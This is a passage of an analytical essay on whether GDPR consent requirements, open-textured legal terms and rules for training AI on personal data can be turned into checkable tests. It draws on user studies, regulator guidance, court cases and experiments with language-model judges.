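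| Highlights and explanations in six timed sections | 14.5% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |

The slides did best, perhaps because those parents encountered the key terms twice. But the groups were small, and the only two designs with a statistically reliable difference were the slides and the last design in the table. Adding explanations and pauses did not steadily improve understanding.

In three of the designs, parents could agree to the policy whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed there, 107 (97.3%) agreed, almost the same share as among those who passed. Agreement therefore did not show whether a parent had understood the policy. Asking people whether they understood did not help much either. In the plain-text group, 81.5% said they understood the terms, but only 17.4% passed.

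These parents were judging an app for a study, and might read more carefully before sharing their own child's data. The quiz was also demanding. The hardest question was about how the company settles disputes, and 32.4% got it right at the first attempt. A parent could fail the quiz by missing that question and one on the legal age limit, yet still know what the app collects.

The other three designs show what would happen if the law required each person to prove their understanding. Parents who failed the test could review the material and try again, but those who failed twice could not consent. In the end 67 of 151 passed, so the test excluded more than half. Some who passed on the second attempt may have recognised the questions, which were the same as before. A service could check understanding this way, but it would turn away many people who wanted to use it and burden the rest.

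### What an 80% requirement leaves open

A test on a sample is less intrusive. Suppose the shop's team writes this requirement: "at least 80% of users can say who will receive the data". It shows the form to 400 people, and 320 answer correctly. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.039

The margin is about four percentage points, so the true share among all users plausibly lies between 76% and 84%. The sample meets the threshold, but the team can't be confident that the whole population does. By the same formula, 335 people would have to answer correctly for the entire range to lie above 80%. The requirement should state whether the threshold applies to the sample's result or to the bottom of the range.

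The team also has to choose the question. If it offers four answers and everyone who doesn't know picks one at random, 80% correct answers mean that only about 73% knew. An open question avoids this, but then someone has to decide which answers count. For a cookie banner, "advertisers" may be too vague an answer, but no one could remember a full list. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a study of the five largest consent platforms in which banners asked for consent on behalf of a median of 315 companies. The choice of topic matters just as much, because a company that may choose its own question can choose an easy one. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the share of correct first answers ranged from 32.4% on disputes to 78.2% on how to have a child's data deleted.

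The result also depends on who is tested. Among the parents, 11.8% of those with a high-school education or less passed at first, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. The study was too small to establish the size of this gap, but a panel of graduates would probably overstate how well people understand the shop's form. Recruitment can also exclude some groups entirely. A panel with no blind users, for example, can't show whether the notice makes sense when a screen reader reads it aloud.

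Someone still has to choose the threshold. If a million people use a service and 80% of them know who receives their data, 200,000 don't, which might be tolerable for a newsletter but unacceptable for medical records. Ma and colleagues also use 80%, but theirs is the share of questions that one person had to answer correctly, and they describe it as a criterion for the study, not a legal standard. If a regulator required 80% of people to reach that score, none of the six designs would come close to meeting the requirement.

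None of these choices is in the GDPR. The closest guidance is an example in the board's guidelines, in which a company receives complaints about unclear purposes. The company shows new texts to independent, representative panels of customers, who report what they understood and rate how clear the text is. It continues until the panels find the information understandable, though the board sets no pass mark, and it keeps a report as evidence.

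If a company can keep testing new texts until a panel approves one, a text that falls short of the requirement may pass by chance. A text that 78% of users understand has nearly a one in five chance of reaching 80% in a sample of 400. If the shop tried five such texts, the chance that at least one would pass is about 60%. A fair requirement would make the company test the winning text again on new people and report the failures as well. It should also measure understanding with questions about the content, since the parents rated their own understanding highly and those ratings were a poor guide to what they had understood.

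### Purposes inside purposes

Specific consent depends on telling purposes apart, and it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Purposes form a hierarchy. The shop's might look like this:

- advertising
  - offers by e-mail
    - a monthly newsletter
    - reminders about an abandoned basket
  - advertisements on other websites
  - passing addresses to partner companies

Let p ⊑ q mean that purpose p falls within purpose q. A programmer might then write:

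consent(u, a, q) AND p ⊑ q IMPLIES permitted(u, a, p)

Under this rule, Alice's consent to advertising permits the newsletter, but her consent to the newsletter doesn't permit advertisements elsewhere. The first inference is valid, but its premise that Alice consented to advertising may be false, because agreement to something as broad as "advertising" may not count as consent.

In a similar example from the board's guidelines, a retailer uses a single request to ask customers for consent to send them marketing e-mails and to share their details with other companies in its group. Both uses are marketing, but the board treats them as two purposes and considers the consent invalid. In another example, a cable network has consent to use viewing habits to suggest films. If it later wants to let third parties use the same data to target advertisements, it needs new consent. This rule guards against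 what the board calls function creep, the gradual widening of a purpose after people have agreed to it.

Dividing purposes more finely doesn't solve the problem. Recital 32 lets one consent cover every operation that serves the same purpose, so the shop needn't ask separately about storing an address and printing it on a label. But the recital doesn't define "the same purpose", and experts divide purposes differently. The advertising industry's framework separates creating an advertising profile from using it. Santos, Rossi and colleagues annotated banners using eight categories rather than eleven, and put profiling in a single one. A program can check that each switch on a form corresponds to one entry in a given list, but not that the list divides purposes at the right level.

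### Vague purposes

The phrase "to improve our services" passes a presence test because it states a purpose, but Alice learns almost nothing from it about what the shop will do. *GDPR transparency draft guidelines published*, a note by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, lists phrases that the Article 29 Working Party did not consider clear and plain, including "We may use your personal data to develop new services". That sentence has a Flesch score of about 53. The even vaguer "We may use your data to make new things" scores 104, so a writer who worked only towards a better score could make the notice less informative.

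Santos, Rossi and colleagues suggest a blacklist of unlawful purposes. Such a list can flag a phrase for an inspector but can't settle whether a purpose is specific enough. The EDPB now states in its summary that "improving user experience" is not specific enough, but the longer guidelines quote an earlier opinion that such a purpose will "usually" fail if the controller gives no more detail, so it may pass with an adequate explanation.

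Companies could also avoid the list by rewording. The annotated banners called advertising marketing, tailored ads, promotional offers and several other things. Searching for hedging words would not help much either. Only 11% of banners contained wording the team coded as vague, such as "may" or "some", while about half gave the user's experience as a purpose, which a banner can do without hedging, as in "We use cookies to improve your experience".

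Santos, Rossi and colleagues define a specific purpose as one detailed enough to show which processing it includes and excludes. A team could turn this definition into a test by giving readers ten possible uses of the data and asking which ones the stated purpose covers. For "to improve our services", some readers would probably include staff reading customers' complaints, or the training of an AI model, and others would not. Wide disagreement would suggest that the purpose is vague. But readers would all agree that "for any purpose we choose" covers all ten uses. The test would therefore also need a limit on how much one purpose may cover, and again someone would have to set it.

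Standard purposes, which Santos, Rossi and colleagues also recommend, would give everyone the same words to test, but the advertising framework shows that this isn't enough. The framework already had a standard vocabulary in 2022, when the Belgian data protection authority found that consent obtained through it was not specific, informed or freely given, as Digiday reports. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), an appeal court annulled that decision on procedural grounds in May 2025. But the court endorsed the authority's reasoning, except on one point about IAB Europe's responsibility, and confirmed a fine of €250,000. A newer version of the framework has, according to Bećirović and colleagues, dealt with many of the criticisms, but one of its eleven purposes is still called "Develop and improve services".

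### Can layers or a chatbot reconcile detail with clarity?

Describing a purpose in more detail makes consent more specific, but it also makes the notice longer. In the plain-language versions by Bećirović and colleagues, the description of one purpose, creating advertising profiles, takes about 100 words, and the descriptions of all eleven purposes take more than 800. Each sentence is easy to read, but few visitors would read that much before opening a news article.

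The board's answer is a layered notice, which puts the essentials on a short first screen and the rest behind a link for readers who want more. But hardly anyone follows the link. Bećirović and colleagues cite a 2023 study by a web analytics company in which 0.4% of visitors opened a banner's detailed settings, while 68% ignored or closed the banner. The study was not peer reviewed, but even if the true share were ten times as large, very few visitors would read the deeper layers. A layered notice therefore works only if the first screen contains whatever could change a person's decision. Someone has to choose those facts, as Ma and colleagues had to choose six questions.

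A chatbot could go further by answering a particular person's question. Alice could ask whether the shop will pass on her address, and get one sentence instead of 800 words. The chatbot could adapt its language to a child or to someone with little education, which would ease the problem of the average reader. It could also ask Alice a question and explain the point again if she got it wrong.

How well this works depends first on the text the chatbot relies on. When Bećirović and colleagues compared o3's reading of 15 banners with their own, the readings matched exactly on nine. On the banner of the software company F5, o3 missed both purposes that involve advertising profiles, so a chatbot relying on that reading might have told a visitor that the site builds no such profile. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can find out from a banner what its author left out,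 and a fluent guess could mislead Alice more than an obvious gap would.

Visitors who close a banner unread are also unlikely to ask a chatbot about it unless the site makes them, which would bring back the burden that parents reported in the experiment. If the shop provides the chatbot, its answers become part of the information on which customers base their consent, and two customers may tick the same box after reading different explanations. Testing the form would no longer cover everything they were told. To prove what Alice knew when she ticked the box, the shop would have to keep a record of each conversation, and those records are themselves personal data.

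## Why do some legal terms resist being made checkable?

The law sets no maximum fee, no pass mark for understanding and no exact limits for a purpose, so anyone who writes a test for valid consent has to choose their own. Lawmakers could fill some of these gaps by drafting in more detail. But in 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that definitions of most ordinary words can't settle every case in advance. If he was right, tests will never match some legal terms exactly, however much detail lawmakers add.

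### Waismann's concepts and Hart's park

Waismann's paper "Verifiability" was about knowledge, not law. Some philosophers hoped to translate every statement about material objects into statements about what people see, hear and feel. Such a translation needs a complete list of the circumstances in which the original statement is true. Waismann replied that nobody can draw up this list for most words about the physical world, because a situation that no one considered may always arise. He called this property of words open texture, and wrote that "There will always remain a margin of uncertainty" (quoted in Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024, *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language*).

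In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the idea of open texture from Waismann's work on whether anyone can fully verify a statement, and used it to explain why courts must sometimes decide what a rule means. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) recounts that Hart placed a car in the "core of settled meaning" and toy cars, bicycles and a tank on a war memorial in a "penumbra of doubt". Hart concluded that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra.

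Consent has clear and doubtful cases too. A customer who ticks an empty box next to a plain sentence has indicated her wishes. The browser extension in *Enforcing the GDPR* is harder to classify, because it creates a consent event from saved settings each time the user enters data. The user acted once, when she chose the settings, and the meaning of "affirmative action" doesn't settle whether that choice counts for every website she visits later.

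### Other ways for a legal text to be unclear

Open texture is only one reason why a legal condition can be hard to test. The remedies differ:

| Problem | Example from consent | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: no sharp boundary on a scale | "Clear" language, which has no exact sentence length at which it stops being clear | A cut-off, such as a readability score |
| Ambiguity: two or more distinct readings | Recital 42 on people unable to "refuse or withdraw consent without detriment", where the last two words may go with both verbs or only the second | A choice between the readings |
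| Balancing: a duty to weigh reasons | "Utmost account" of tying in Article 7(4) | A decision in each case |
| Open texture: a case nobody foresaw | Whether a saved browser setting is an affirmative action | A decision once the case arises |
| Factual indeterminacy: unknown facts | What Orange România's sales agents told customers | Evidence |

Witt, Huggins and colleagues point out in *Encoding legislation* (2023) that nobody can remove factual indeterminacy in advance. Ambiguity is often easier to deal with. For example, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines protect people from detriment whether they refuse or withdraw consent, so a programmer can adopt that reading of recital 42.

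The lawmaker deliberately chose balancing, in which someone has to judge how much each consideration matters. Heydari and Leowald cite the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who contrasts balancing with *subsumption*, where a conclusion follows from a rule and a classification of the facts. For example, leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged is not consent, so a customer who left one unchanged did not consent. A flat ban on tying would have called for subsumption instead.

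The problems also overlap. A minimum readability score removes some vagueness, but it gives no result for a company that explains its data use in a video, so the cut-off itself has open texture. Some researchers use "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, apply it to vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract wording.

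### Does every test eventually go wrong?

The case against checkable versions of open-textured terms has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A checkable requirement fixes in advance what counts as meeting it.
2. An open-textured term leaves this unfixed for some new cases.
3. Therefore, any checkable version of an open-textured term will sometimes diverge from it.

The premises support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the test answers a question nobody with legal authority has yet settled. If the term has no settled application to a new case, the test's result becomes wrong only if a court later decides the other way.

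Open-textured terms are still a problem when software enforces the law, because a programmer usually settles what they mean. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) makes this complaint about regulations on tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers have been driving. Software enforces these regulations automatically, but their text is often unclear, so programmers end up deciding what is legal. The paper therefore calls for laws of this kind to be as precise as a mathematical text, and raises the possibility of making the algorithm itself the official law. That would remove the conflict between program and statute, but only by giving up open-textured terms.

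A program could instead leave doubtful cases to a person. Catala, a programming language for statutes, can report a conflict when two exceptions apply at once, and a gap when no provision applies. But a program can't detect every unforeseen case that is doubtful. If the park's program bars everything with an engine, it will bar the tank on the war memorial without reporting a conflict, because the tank has an engine.

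The argument is weakest against proxies meant only as necessary conditions, such as the test for pre-ticked boxes. Such a test can be sound even if nobody can define a genuine choice.

However, even a necessary condition can have unforeseen cases. Suppose Alice ticks the shop's empty marketing box but leaves before finishing the form. When she returns, the page restores her entries, including the tick, and she submits the form. The test reports a violation because the box was ticked when the page loaded, but Alice had placed the tick herself, whereas in *Planet49* the company had placed it. A more careful test would check who placed the tick, but it would still be open to other cases its author hadn't foreseen. Such cases are probably rare, so the test remains useful, but its result is a strong presumption rather than proof.

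### How courts turn standards into rules

Lawyers distinguish *rules* from *standards*. A speed limit is a rule, because it fixes what is allowed before anyone drives. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because much of what it requires becomes clear only when a court applies it to a particular driver. Rules are easier to check, but they cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Standards can adapt to circumstances, but people can't always tell in advance how to comply with them.

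Courts gradually derive rules from standards, as the CJEU did when it ruled out pre-ticked boxes. Heydari and Leowald explain this with the philosopher John Horty's theory, in which each judgment ranks the reasons for and against a decision. Suppose a court bans a moped from the park because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The same two reasons apply to a motor scooter, so a later court must ban it too. A child's tricycle is too slow to endanger pedestrians, so the court must allow it. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has ranked, so the next court may decide either way.

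*Planet49* fits this pattern. The Frankfurt court pointed out that a user could remove the pre-set tick, but the CJEU gave more weight to the doubt about whether a user who left it there had chosen it. The same two reasons apply to a banner that treats scrolling as consent, so a court that ranks them the same way will reject it. Alice's restored tick is more like the ambulance, because she placed it herself and the CJEU did not have to weigh that fact.

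Heydari and Leowald infer that the doubtful area shrinks as judgments accumulate, which would let a program check more of the law. The record on consent gives less reason to expect this. In the Meta judgment, the CJEU settled that dominance alone doesn't make consent invalid, but it also introduced the term "appropriate fee", which courts and regulators will have to interpret for years. Horty's theory also describes common-law systems, where earlier decisions bind later courts, whereas the CJEU can depart from its own judgments. New technology also continues to create new cases.

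Companies can't wait for a legal question to be settled, because their software has to use some interpretation now. Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues discuss how organisations reach "closure" on such questions for their own purposes. A mistaken interpretation can do great damage once it is in a program. Witt and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robodebt" system, which contained legal errors and raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. It led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

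### Designs that pass the test and defeat its point

A proxy can also become less informative because companies know about it. Suppose that, before regulators check for reject buttons, most websites that have one belong to owners who want visitors to choose freely. The button is then a fairly good sign of a fair banner. Once regulators start checking, companies that want as many acceptances as possible will add one too, and the button will be a much weaker sign that the rest of the design is fair.

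A company can easily satisfy the rule r ≤ a, under which refusing may take no more clicks than accepting, and still discourage refusal. It can offer two buttons of the same size and label them "Accept" and "Continue with limited support". Either choice takes one click, but visitors may worry about what they will lose by refusing. A regulator could ban that label, but the company could test others until it found one that discouraged refusal equally well.

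People can also manipulate the facts that go into a correct program. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that tax software calculates reliably and that illegal results mostly come from how people sort real events into accounting categories. In a consent system, a company could log advertising as "service improvement", and an enforcer would then compare the wrong purpose with the user's choices.

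A standard such as "freely given" lets a court reject a consent banner that passes every published test but still pressures visitors. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) found that people may similarly blame someone who violates a law's perceived intention without breaking its literal terms. Courts can reject such banners as long as passing the tests is necessary for valid consent but not sufficient. If a regulator promised that any banner passing the tests was lawful, companies would gain certainty, but they would also have a strong incentive to look for designs that pass and still pressure visitors.

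### What the agreement experiments measure

If a term is open-textured, people who apply it separately should disagree about some cases. Several experiments have measured similar disagreement in programs, notation, the choice of words to flag, and judgments about consent.

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues studied the enforcement of speed limits, which looks easy to automate. They gave 52 programmers the limits and a car's recorded speeds from an hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a written specification reviewed by a computer scientist and a lawyer (Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013). According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anything from no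 tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had exact numbers, but they had to decide what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, while a sensor that records continuously may produce hundreds during one spell of speeding. They also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, such as those that sometimes occurred on hills even with cruise control set to the limit. The experiment measured how far the programs' results differed, not which programs were right. Because the groups had different instructions, the full range of results doesn't measure disagreement alone. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and the other wanted a back door for herself.

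Witt and colleagues measured how similarly people write legal rules in code. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on such projects, translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a logical language. They first had to define the basic terms, such as "the work is for research or study", and then combine them into rules. In the first week they worked alone. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, and then worked separately again. The similarity of two people's lists is the number of terms they share, divided by the average length of their lists:

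| | Week 1, alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

"Cleaning" meant standardising capital letters and verb tenses, removing words like "the", and fixing rules that wouldn't run. It raised the similarity of the first week's terms from about 4% to 40% without changing how the participants understood the law, so much of the original difference was in notation. One participant used a single term for research or study where another used eight. The meeting probably helped, but the participants worked on different sections of the Act each week, so the difference between the two columns can't be attributed to the meeting alone.

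The measure can also miss disagreement. The first week's sections were about "fair dealing", which allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. If all three participants had written a single term for "the dealing is fair", they would have matched perfectly, even if they disagreed about every actual case. Programmers who all write consent(u, a, p) and leave someone else to decide what counts as consent would also match, even if they disagreed about when a user has consented.

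In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), Guitton and colleagues had 26 participants mark the words in a legal text that they considered open-textured. Pairs of participants reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.7. If two people each marked a fifth of the words, they would agree on 68% of all words by chance, and a kappa of 0.7 would mean that they agreed on about 90%. Four annotators were nearly as good as more than twenty at finding the clauses that contain open texture. A small team could therefore mark the parts of a law that need a human decision before anyone starts programming. But these results concern only which words are open-textured. Two lawyers can agree that "genuine choice" is open-textured and still disagree about whether Meta's subscription offers one.

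Santos, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning*, came closest to measuring agreement on consent itself. (This is Sarah Santos, not the Santos of the cookie-banner studies.) Three researchers applied eight consent requirements to 18 examples from the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, after removing the board's conclusions. They could answer yes, no, "information missing" or "rubric unclear". Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 when they worked alone and 1 after they discussed their differences.

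The first figure is low, given that the board wrote the examples to illustrate its guidance, though some of the disagreement may have been about how much information an example contained. The second shows that three people can settle their differences by talking, but another three might settle them differently.

The researchers agreed on the individual requirements but still made errors in combining them. Their formula for freely given consent is ¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ ¬D, where P stands for a power imbalance, C for bundling with other terms, G for separate choices and D for detriment. Their own summary of the guidelines accepts consent under a power imbalance if the controller demonstrates that refusing has no detriment, but ¬P rules out consent whenever there is a power imbalance. They also defined D to mean that a person can refuse or withdraw and "incur no detriment", so ¬D, taken literally, requires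 a detriment. Like the DAPRECO error in Article 7(1), this would be easy to miss in a long list of formulas.

### Language models as judges

Santos, Breaux and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4. It correctly recognised when a design met a requirement 96.7% of the time, and when it didn't 93.2% of the time. An older model had written the designs from app store descriptions, so the cases may have been clearer than real disputes. Still, a model this accurate could judge whether consent was "freely given" on every form on the web, which no authority could do, though it would also need to be consistent.

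Two studies from 2025 found serious inconsistency. One of them, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave three models the same 500 legal disputes several times and asked which party should win. The models changed their answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the disputes. All three changed their answers on 24 disputes, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, so some disputes seem to be difficult for models in general.

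*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language. Changing the form of a question could change a model's answer, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's. Some models gave the same answer to most questions regardless of the facts, so their consistency was not evidence of accuracy.

These studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Newer models are much more capable, so their rates of instability are probably lower. But even with better models, accuracy is hard to measure where the law itself has no settled answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows this with essays from the Thai bar exam. Human examiners and models agreed where the marking rules covered both parts of the assessment, but the humans split into two groups where the rules left the quality of reasoning to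 the examiner. One group put an essay that lacked the decisive citation in tier 7 and the other put it in tier 4, and both could justify their choice from the regulations. The models' marks overwhelmingly matched the majority's.

An authority that chose a model by how well it agreed with a panel of experts would therefore tend to adopt the majority view and lose the minority's. It also could not treat agreement among several models as evidence that a question is settled, because the models agreed on essays on which the examiners disagreed. If courts later adopted the minority reading of "detriment", a whole set of models might have to change at once.

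Suppose a regulator required version 3 of model M, given a specified prompt and the form, to answer "freely given" in at least nine of ten runs. This requirement is checkable, but the model's answer is another proxy. The regulator still has to choose the model, prompt and threshold, and any of these choices could change the result for thousands of websites. Discretion therefore moves from the judge who decides a case to the people who set up the test.

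That may sometimes be an improvement, because similar cases would more often be treated alike and anyone could examine the prompt. Companies could also run the model on their own forms before publishing them, which would help honest companies find mistakes but would also let others reword a form until the model accepted it. A person who disagreed with the result would have little way to challenge a threshold of nine in ten, whereas in court she could present facts that the form doesn't contain, hear the judge's reasons and appeal. A regulator could preserve these options by using the model only to select forms for human review, but then the model wouldn't have made "freely given" checkable.

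### Arguing about the premises, checking the structure

Some legal scholars think it is important that legal terms leave room for argument. COHUBICOL's *Research Study on Text-Driven Law*, in a chapter by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, traces the contestability of law to the ambiguity or open texture of legal concepts. Because natural language allows more than one interpretation, a person can challenge the one that an authority or company applies to her. The consumer federation in *Planet49* made such a challenge and won. If the law had defined consent by a closed checklist that allowed pre-ticked boxes users could untick, the federation would have had to ask lawmakers to change it.

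Baldini and De Benedetto also consider open texture useful, within reasonable limits. Their example is the technical-sounding word "algorithm". In an Italian case from 2021, the first court and the appeal court used different notions of it. Baldini and De Benedetto see these as two ways of making an open concept more precise to balance the interests at stake. If the law had to be mathematically precise, someone would have had to choose one notion before the dispute arose.

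This view leaves room for some use of code. In a defence of "Rules as Code" quoted by COHUBICOL, Waddington suggests that this movement to produce machine-readable laws isn't really about automating legal decisions. A program can calculate a one-month deadline while people continue to argue about what counts as a genuine choice.

Heydari and Leowald propose checking the argument about an open-textured term. In their design, a language model translates the law and the facts into a formal language, and a small separate program checks every step. For a deadline, the program can certify the result if the formal version of the law is correct. For an open-textured term, it can certify that the argument addresses every required point in the right order and that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't certify the premises.

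For free consent, the program could require an assessor to consider detriment, tying, separate choices, imbalance of power and ease of refusal, and to record a finding and a reason for each. If she found that refusing caused a detriment but concluded that consent was free, the program would reject the argument. It couldn't determine whether losing access to a video archive is a detriment, but it would show where she had decided that question, which would make her decision easier to challenge. In this respect, the proposal supports the contestability that Hildebrandt wants to protect.

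But the structure is also open to dispute, because someone has to decide which points are required and how they relate. The formula by Santos, Breaux and colleagues shows that this decision can be wrong even when the list of points comes from a regulator. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a formal version may contain the wrong rule, and they haven't yet tested their design against other legal AI systems. An assessor could also enter the same stock reason on every form.

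A fixed structure is especially awkward for Article 7(4), which leaves the list of relevant circumstances open. An employee might feel unable to refuse for a reason that none of the five points covers. The program could include a field for other circumstances, but it could check only that the assessor had filled it in.

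## Does the method carry over to data used to train AI?

Suppose Alice has written reviews on the shop's website for years, and the shop wants to train an AI model on them. *Training* adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training data well. The shop has Alice's e-mail address and can ask for her consent. Another developer might copy the same reviews by *scraping*, the automated collection of web pages, and have no account or address it could use to ask her.

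### What becomes of each requirement

| Requirement for consent | A service's own users | People in scraped data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior request | The service can ask before training | The developer has no channel for asking |
| Purpose | The request can name training, but not every later use of the model | The same problem |
| Information | A notice in the account or by e-mail | Usually a public notice that few will see |
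| Proof | A record of each person's choice | Records of the sources and of the reasons for using them |
| Withdrawal | Effective for future training runs | An objection, if the person learns of the scraping and the developer can find her data |

Developers who scrape data usually can't meet the requirement to ask for consent first. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October, conclude that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping. Publishing something isn't consent either. Alice posted her reviews to help other customers, which doesn't indicate that she wants a chatbot trained on them.

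Even when the developer can ask for consent, the purpose is hard to state. "To train AI models" covers both a small program that sorts reviews by topic and a general chatbot that could imitate Alice's writing, so the problem of vague purposes returns on a larger scale. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB expects developers to give some detail, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether they plan to sell it. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, the 2026 draft recommends naming at least the objective, for example whether it is commercial or scientific. A program can check that Alice's reviews went only into the training runs she agreed to, but it can't check what people later do with the model.

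The duty to inform people changes more for scraped data. A controller that did not get the data directly from the person may skip individual notices if they are impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In one EDPB example, a developer collects 20 years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough. In another, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and e-mail addresses, and must write to each of them. The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for disproportionate effort.

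A program could check the public notice for the required items, such as the categories of data and the sources. The board also recommends a searchable list of scraped web addresses with the dates of collection. Alice could use such a list to find out whether the developer had copied the shop's website, but she would first have to know that the developer exists.

As evidence, a developer can record the address of each page, when it copied the page and which filters it applied. These records show how it collected the data, but not whom the data describe. The EDPB acknowledges that a developer that scrapes data may struggle to determine which personal data it has collected, so it is "not obvious" how to demonstrate compliance. The developer must still do so.

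### Legitimate interest instead of consent

Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which the GDPR allows under three conditions. The developer must pursue a legitimate interest (I), the processing must be necessary for it (N), and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it (O):

legal basis exists ⟺ I ∧ N ∧ ¬O

The list is complete, unlike the tests for valid consent, which give only necessary conditions. But someone has to judge whether each condition is met, and the third requires weighing competing considerations.

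According to the EDPB, an interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users may qualify. Processing is unnecessary if the developer could reach its goal just as effectively in a less intrusive way, such as by training a model without personal data. The balancing test then covers the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. The board quotes the Meta judgment, in which the CJEU doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing.

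A service's own users often have different expectations from people whose data is scraped. The shop has a direct relationship with Alice and can tell her its plans, although the EDPB warns that a paragraph in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean she should expect her data to be used for training. Under the draft guidelines, expectations about scraped data depend on the website. Users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their posts if a freely accessible platform tells them that others may do so and does nothing to prohibit it, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and rules out AI training.

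If people's interests would override the developer's, the developer can add safeguards that tip the balance. Several of those the EDPB suggests are easy to check:

- a waiting period between collecting the data and training on them
- an unconditional opt-out before training begins
- replacement of names and e-mail addresses with invented ones
- a way to report that a model has reproduced someone's data.

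None of these guarantees a lawful result, and a developer may not need all of them. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards. In 2024 the board listed respect for websites' objections to scraping as a possible safeguard. The 2026 draft lists it under data minimisation, a principle that binds every controller. A developer that skips websites that object passes the same technical test under both texts, but under the draft this may not count in its favour in the balancing.

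In one of the draft's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and harmful output, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. Most real projects probably fall between these two clear cases.

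In the best-known ruling on a service's own users, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request in May 2025 to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would work as well. They gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta had announced its plans and removed direct identifiers such as names, and that users could object or make their posts private. They also found that Meta had not combined data across services in the way the Digital Markets Act restricts. This was a summary ruling in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't settle the question for other courts or for the CJEU.

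Public posts also contain sensitive data, such as remarks about a friend's illness, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The Cologne court drew on *GC and Others*, a CJEU judgment about search engines, and held that the ban on processing such remarks about third parties takes effect only when the person affected asks for removal. The EDPB also applies that judgment to scraping, but says developers must filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any they miss as soon as they identify it, and keep the finished model from revealing the rest.

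### What people can do about it

A person who never consented can't withdraw consent, but she can object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, Alice must give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer may continue if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. Withdrawing consent requires no reason, and the controller can't refuse it. The unconditional opt-out that the board recommends therefore resembles withdrawal more closely than the right to object does.

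For a program, the difference between consent and an opt-out lies in what happens when the log contains nothing from Alice. In the notation used for enforcement, the two policies for training model m on her item d are:

trains(m, d, Alice) IMPLIES ONCE consents(Alice)

trains(m, d, Alice) IMPLIES NOT ONCE objects(Alice)

If the log is empty, the first policy forbids training and the second allows it. They are equally easy to enforce. But Alice's silence may mean that she approves, that she doesn't care or that she has never heard of the developer, and the second policy allows training in all three cases. *Planet49* rules out treating silence as consent for this reason.

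Supporters of opt-outs can reply that an opt-out needn't be consent, because another legal basis applies, and that it gives people some control where nobody could ask them. An opt-in could also leave out most of the data, since few people answer such requests, and those who do may not be typical. This reply is legally sound, but it changes what a test should measure. The validity of consent depends on each person's act, while the value of an opt-out depends on how many people know about it, can find it and see it take effect. An opt-out could fully satisfy the second policy even if only 1% of users had heard of it.

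### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to write reliance on legitimate interest into the GDPR. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, the reform package of November 2025, would have added an Article 88c naming legitimate interest as a legal ground for developing and operating AI, and a new exception for sensitive data, according to the Council of the EU's summary for national delegations. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes a third change, under which data would not always count as personal even if someone could use them to identify a person.

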